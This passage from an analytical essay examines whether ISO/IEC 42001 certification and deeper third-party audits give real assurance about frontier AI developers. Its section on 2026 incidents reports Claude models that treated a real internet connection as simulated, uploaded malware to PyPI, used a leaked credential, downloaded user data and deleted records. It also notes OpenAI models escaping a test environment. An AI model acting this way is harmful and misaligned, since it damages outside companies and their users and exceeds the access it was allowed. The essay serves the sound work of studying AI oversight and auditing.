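The reforms also replace the single standard with three tiers, the strictest of which will apply to organizations such as telecommunications carriers and data-centre operators. Regulators will monitor companies while their certificates are valid and can revoke a certificate if the company does not fix serious deficiencies in time. The government scheduled the monitoring and revocation rules for the second half of 2026, and the tiers for 2027.

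Certification will also become compulsory for large holders of personal data, with thresholds based on revenue and data volume. Researchers could then compare breaches at companies just above and just below the thresholds, since these companies should be similar in most respects other than the obligation to certify.

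## The arguments for and against ISO/IEC 42001 as assurance about frontier AI

Nobody appears to have compared outcomes at organizations with and without an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate. *LAAF* (2026), which proposes an accountability framework for language-model applications, points out that accredited certification began only in 2024–2025. Supporters and critics therefore argue from the text of the standard, studies of older standards and analogies with other industries.

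### Requirements for developers and auditors

ISO/IEC 42001 adds two assessments to the shared template. According to Dhiman, an organization must assess its AI risks and the impact of any system that could seriously affect individuals, groups or society. A bank that screens loan applications with a model might list an outage as a risk to its business, while its impact assessment would have to consider what happens to an applicant whom the model wrongly rejects. A frontier developer doing an impact assessment properly would have to consider people who never use its products, such as the victims of a cyberattack that its model helped carry out.

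An annex to the standard lists 38 reference controls covering policy, roles, impact assessment, data, transparency, dealings with third parties and the system's life cycle from design through testing to operation. However, the standard does not define an unacceptable risk. Dhiman notes that the definition has to come from context, contracts or the law. Two developers could therefore find the same dangerous capability in their models and both keep their certificates, even if only one of them held its model back.

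ISO/IEC 42006, published in July 2025, adds rules for the bodies that audit against ISO/IEC 42001. ISO (2025) says these auditors need specialised knowledge because AI raises unusual problems of ethics, data quality, risk and transparency. The contents list in ISO/IEC (2025) includes conflicts of interest, technical competence, the use of outside experts, the scope of certificates and surveillance audits, but no heading concerns testing an AI system. Rules and worked examples for calculating audit length fill 14 of the standard's 31 pages.

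### Certificates at AI developers

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, announced its certificate on 13 January 2025 (Anthropic, 2025). Schellman, which the ANSI National Accreditation Board has accredited, issued the certificate. The announcement describes the scope only as "our AI management system" and refers readers to the certificate on the company's Trust Center. The Cloud Security Alliance's public registry entry, *STAR Registry Listing for Anthropic, PBC* (2025), gives no scope.

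Amazon Web Services (AWS) was more specific, with a November 2024 certificate that covered Amazon Bedrock, Amazon Q Business, Amazon Textract and Amazon Transcribe. Bedrock gives customers access to large general-purpose models, but Textract reads text from documents and Transcribe turns speech into text, so much of this scope has little to do with frontier AI. Patil's *AWS successfully completed its first surveillance audit for ISO 42001:2023* reports that the audit, a year later, produced no findings. This is only mildly reassuring, because auditors work from samples.

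OpenAI's *Product compliance status* (2026), dated 28 July, shows which products fall under ISO/IEC 27001, its privacy extension ISO/IEC 27701, SOC 2 and several American government programmes, but has no entry for ISO/IEC 42001. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* describes the company's approach to risk as "informed by" standards that include ISO/IEC 42001, a statement a company can make without any audit.

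AWS and Anthropic both obtained their first certificates before ISO and IEC had published the rules for AI auditors. Their certifiers still had to follow the general rules for certifiers and may have had plenty of AI expertise, but no published international standard yet specified what AI expertise they needed.

### The case for certification

Anthropic presents its certificate as "independent validation" that it has a comprehensive framework for identifying, assessing and mitigating risks. This is a reasonable description of what a management-system audit can establish. The company goes further by listing "rigorous testing and monitoring to verify systems behave as intended" among the key elements. An auditor can confirm that a developer has a testing programme and follows it, but that does not show whether the tests would reveal dangerous behaviour.

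DNV's *Navigating AI Governance and Assurance* makes the commercial argument for certification. Users often cannot tell how an AI system reaches its decisions, and DNV argues that this "trust gap" will hold back sales until an independent party can vouch for the developer. It also argues that a management system forces a company to think before it acts. DNV sells certification, and it supports these claims with reasoning rather than data on outcomes.

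Cihon and colleagues offer a better argument because they use research on older standards. They cite studies which found that firms certified to ISO 14001 were more likely to have environmental management practices, and that firms with those practices performed better environmentally. They also cite similar evidence for ISO 9000, and conclude that well-designed certification can change what companies do. In 2021 they found AI certification schemes for systems, individuals and organizations but none for management processes, a gap that ISO/IEC 42001 later filled.

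Both steps in the environmental evidence are correlations, so selection could explain them. The conclusion also depends on continuous assessment, independent evidence and serious consequences for failure. ISO/IEC 42001 only partly meets these conditions, because auditors usually return once a year and a firm that fails can correct its faults in private and then pass.

Cihon and colleagues report that some studies suggest firms with higher revenues adopt standards more fully because they can afford to, which favours frontier developers. They also recommend building certification around governance, as a management-system standard does, because governance stays relevant as the technology changes. But they doubt that certification could work for AI that matches or exceeds people in many domains, because people might be powerless to correct the problems that certification revealed. For such systems,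 they see a role for certification mainly during development, while people are still in control.

### From commercial gains to rare harms

The evidence on the older standards is mostly about profits and sales, and it is a poor guide to severe accidents. A pump maker can improve its pumps within months by measuring leaks and correcting their causes, but a frontier developer cannot learn this way from a catastrophe that has never happened. Even workplace injuries, the outcome closest to safety in the ISO 9001 research, barely changed after certification.

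Counting severe accidents at AI developers would not settle the matter soon either, because certification could halve the risk without the counts showing any benefit. Suppose that five certified developers each have a 1% chance of a severe accident each year, and five uncertified developers each have a 2% chance. After ten years, there is only a 47% chance that the certified group has had fewer accidents. There is an 18% chance that it has had more, and otherwise the groups tie, most often with no accidents at all.

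Near misses are more common than disasters, and Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues point out that in aviation and nuclear power they often give early warning of serious failures. A certified developer that records near misses and fixes their causes might therefore become safer before any disaster occurs. This is plausible, but the financial studies do not test it.

### What a process certificate misses

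Critics and supporters largely agree that the certificate does not cover the safety of a model. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) adds that it does not show that a system is lawful or fair. *CEDAR-42001* (2026), which deals with AI in physical systems such as robotaxis, responds to these limits by adding a separate technical diagnosis of the system while leaving the audit finding unchanged.

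Certificates can also become outdated. *SECure* (2020), a proposal for certifying the social and environmental effects of AI, argues that a certificate describes a system at one moment and should therefore expire quickly. It also proposes that the certificate show which parts of the system the assessors covered. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, warn that audit conclusions about AI can become misleading within days or weeks because developers keep changing their models, filters and tools.

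This objection is much stronger against claims about a model than about a management system, because a sound procedure for deciding whether to release a model can outlast many models. Brundage and colleagues count governance and safety culture among the parts of a company that change slowly, and suggest assessing them in depth once or twice a year. The yearly ISO/IEC 42001 audit is about frequent enough for those parts, but far too infrequent for a customer who wants to know how this month's model behaves.

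An accurate audit can still mislead if its scope is narrow. Brundage and colleagues describe how an auditor may examine a well-controlled public product while the developer runs a riskier model internally, or may find strong security around a product while the servers that store the model's weights are poorly protected. The weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and a thief who copies them can run the model without its safeguards. Certificates can vary considerably in scope, as they did among South Korea's certified companies.

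They also fear that audits will turn into box-ticking, because companies work towards whatever the auditor measures. Their evidence comes from financial auditing, where American inspectors have repeatedly criticised auditors for following procedures while missing larger problems. Research on symbolic adoption of ISO 9001 supports the concern more directly, because ISO 9001 and ISO/IEC 42001 both use management-system audits.

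### Audits with deeper access

As an alternative, Brundage and colleagues propose that independent auditors receive confidential information and test the developer's claims themselves. They define four levels of assurance. At the lower levels, auditors still take much of what the developer tells them on trust, while at the highest they should be able to detect deliberate deception.

| Level | Usual length | What auditors examine | What they may still miss | Estimated cost |
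|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Weeks to a few months | One system, with limited internal information | Gaps between documents and practice; concealment | $300,000–600,000 |
| 2 | Months | Key systems, internal records and staff in several departments | Problems outside the sample; sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more |
| 3 | Several years | All systems and decisions, with continuous monitoring | Tampering with the monitoring; collusion | Several million dollars a year |
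| 4 | Continuous | Everything, with hardware checks and unannounced inspections | Methods of evasion that nobody has foreseen | Several million dollars a year |

In January 2026 they considered only the first level achievable immediately and recommended it as the baseline for frontier AI. They wanted the most advanced developers to reach the second level soon, and thought the third and fourth still needed research. One of the first audits they placed at level 1 is a review by METR, a non-profit AI evaluator, of Anthropic's report on the risk that its models might sabotage its work.

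An ISO/IEC 42001 audit does not fit neatly on this scale because it can cover a whole company's governance but does not require auditors to test a model. A level 1 audit tests one system and reveals little about the rest of the company, so a developer could benefit from having both. Auditors begin to combine governance review with system testing only at level 2, for example by repeating some of the company's own tests and checking whether managers followed the release procedure.

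The proposal rests mostly on analogy. Brundage and colleagues draw on food safety, consumer products, aviation and other safety-critical engineering, penetration testing and financial auditing, and cite cases such as Enron and the Boeing 737 MAX. These cases show how oversight can fail, but not how often it does. Brundage and colleagues also mention ISO 27001 certification as part of a mature system of conventional security audits, and warn that checks on AI-specific protections, such as those for model weights, are far less developed. Matus and Veale (2022), in *Certification Systems for Machine Learning*, also argue by analogy, but they draw on research into sustainability certification, where buyers also cannot see how a product was made.

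There is some direct evidence that deeper access helps. Brundage and colleagues report that government testers in Britain and the United States found safety problems in unreleased models, which the developers then fixed. This shows that outside testers can find faults that a developer has missed, but not how many faults the testers miss. Several of the paper's contributors have an interest in its proposal, as DNV does in certification. They work for organizations that evaluate AI, including METR and Apollo Research, and would probably gain work if developers adopted the proposal.

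### Whether auditors can judge frontier risks

BSI's *BS ISO/IEC 42006:2025* (2025) describes AI management systems as a "new certification market" that needs its own competence criteria. (BSI, the British standards body, also sells certification.) An auditor who knows the standard well can check whether a developer has assigned responsibility for testing, but judging the quality of the tests takes different skills, especially for risks such as biological weapons or deception by a model.

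People with those skills are scarce. Brundage and colleagues estimate that specialized organizations employ only a few hundred people to evaluate the safety of frontier AI. They suggest that a lead auditor bring in specialists, and ISO/IEC 42006 also has a section on outside technical experts. But expertise would not solve the whole problem, because developers' own specialists have far better access and can still miss serious faults, as happened at Anthropic in 2026.

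### Who chooses and pays the auditor

Under ISO's rules, the developer chooses and pays its certifier. Brundage and colleagues warn of "rubber stamping" when auditors compete for contracts from the companies they assess. They suggest that insurers, a fund run by a regulator or an industry levy could pay instead, but recommend more research before settling on a funding model. At level 3, they would require someone other than the audited company to pay.

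The best evidence on a different payment model comes from a randomized trial in the Indian state of Gujarat. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan, 2013) studied factories that had to hire private auditors to measure their pollution. Under the usual system, auditors tended to report emissions just below the legal limit when the true level was higher. For a randomly chosen group of factories, the researchers assigned the auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund and had some of the measurements repeated. These auditors reported much more truthfully, and the factories reduced their pollution.

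This is strong evidence that the usual arrangement can corrupt audits and that reform can improve outcomes as well as reports. The researchers made several changes at once, so the trial cannot show how much of the effect came from the payment alone. The reform would also be harder to copy for ISO/IEC 42001, because a second team can remeasure the smoke from a chimney but has no equivalent way to measure whether a company's risk assessment is adequate. The closest substitute may be for another auditor to repeat the whole audit with the same access, which Brundage and colleagues suggest as a way to inspect auditors.

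Large certifiers have one advantage over specialised AI auditors because they depend less on any single client. DNV reports that 80,000 companies use its certification and training services, so it could probably afford to lose any one AI developer. A specialised auditor with only a handful of possible clients would find the loss much harder to afford, and might also lose access to the developer's future models.

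### The 2026 Claude incidents

In September 2026, 20 months after announcing its ISO/IEC 42001 certificate, Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which Claude models broke into real companies' systems during cybersecurity tests. According to their instructions, the models had no internet access, but a configuration error had left the test environments, which an outside partner built, connected to it.

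In the worst incident, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded malicious software to PyPI, a public repository for Python programs. Fifteen systems installed it. One of them leaked a credential, which the model used to enter a security company's database. In another incident, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that had the same name as its fictional target, downloaded user data and deleted records.

Anthropic at first considered the incidents closer to operational failures. After further analysis, it concluded that the models had also behaved badly by explaining away evidence that their surroundings were real and pursuing their tasks recklessly. The company acknowledged that its pre-release auditing "did not warn us that misalignment of this severity was present".

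The case shows that a certified developer's testing cannot be relied on to reveal how its models behave. It also involved two kinds of failure. Checking that a partner has cut off a test environment from the internet is an ordinary management task, and the standard has controls for third parties. A good process audit might have caught a missing check, especially if the auditor had tested the connection instead of reading about it. The same audit could hardly have predicted that Mythos 5's reasoning would lead it to the false conclusion that the internet was a simulation.

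One case cannot show whether certification made such incidents more or less likely, because nobody knows what Anthropic would have done without it. The company's public description of the certificate's scope also does not make clear whether the certified system included these test environments. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) notes that on 21 July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had broken out of an isolated test environment. Comparing the two companies does not help much, because OpenAI does not list the certificate and had similar problems within months of Anthropic's.

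The number of incidents a company reports also depends on how thoroughly it searches for them. Anthropic's first search covered about 141,000 transcripts and missed some relevant ones. After finding the fourth incident, it searched about 481 million transcripts and found no others as severe. A company that never searched would have reported nothing and looked safer, much as a firm with poor monitoring can appear to have few data breaches.

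Anthropic responded much as a company with a management system is supposed to. It notified the affected parties, investigated the causes, added tests for the behaviour and set new requirements for its partners. It also gave METR wide access to transcripts and staff for an independent investigation. But a company that cared about safety might have done all this without a certificate, so the response is only weak evidence for the improvement view.

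### A weak certificate as a minimum

Even a limited audit could rule out the worst-run companies, since a developer that has never assigned responsibility for AI risks, or never assessed how its systems affect people, should struggle to pass. Certification may also prepare companies for regulation. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* says a company with an ISO/IEC 42001 system should already have done much of the work needed to comply with the European Union's AI Act. However, *Self-Certification of High-Risk AI Systems* (2026) cautions that a certificate does not automatically mean compliance, and the legal presumption of compliance will come from following separate European standards.

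The danger is that people will treat ISO/IEC 42001 certification as more than a minimum. *Operationalizing Regulations into Code* (2026) uses the standard to judge the "operational maturity" of companies that supply language models. This is reasonable as one criterion among several, but a buyer who relied on it alone could choose a certified company with an unsafe model over an uncertified company with a safer one.

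A weak certificate can do harm if it replaces a better check or earns its holder legal protection. Brundage and colleagues warn that giving developers a broad shield from liability in return for shallow audits by unqualified auditors would leave almost everyone worse off. South Korea gives companies with security certificates a milder form of legal protection by reducing their fines.
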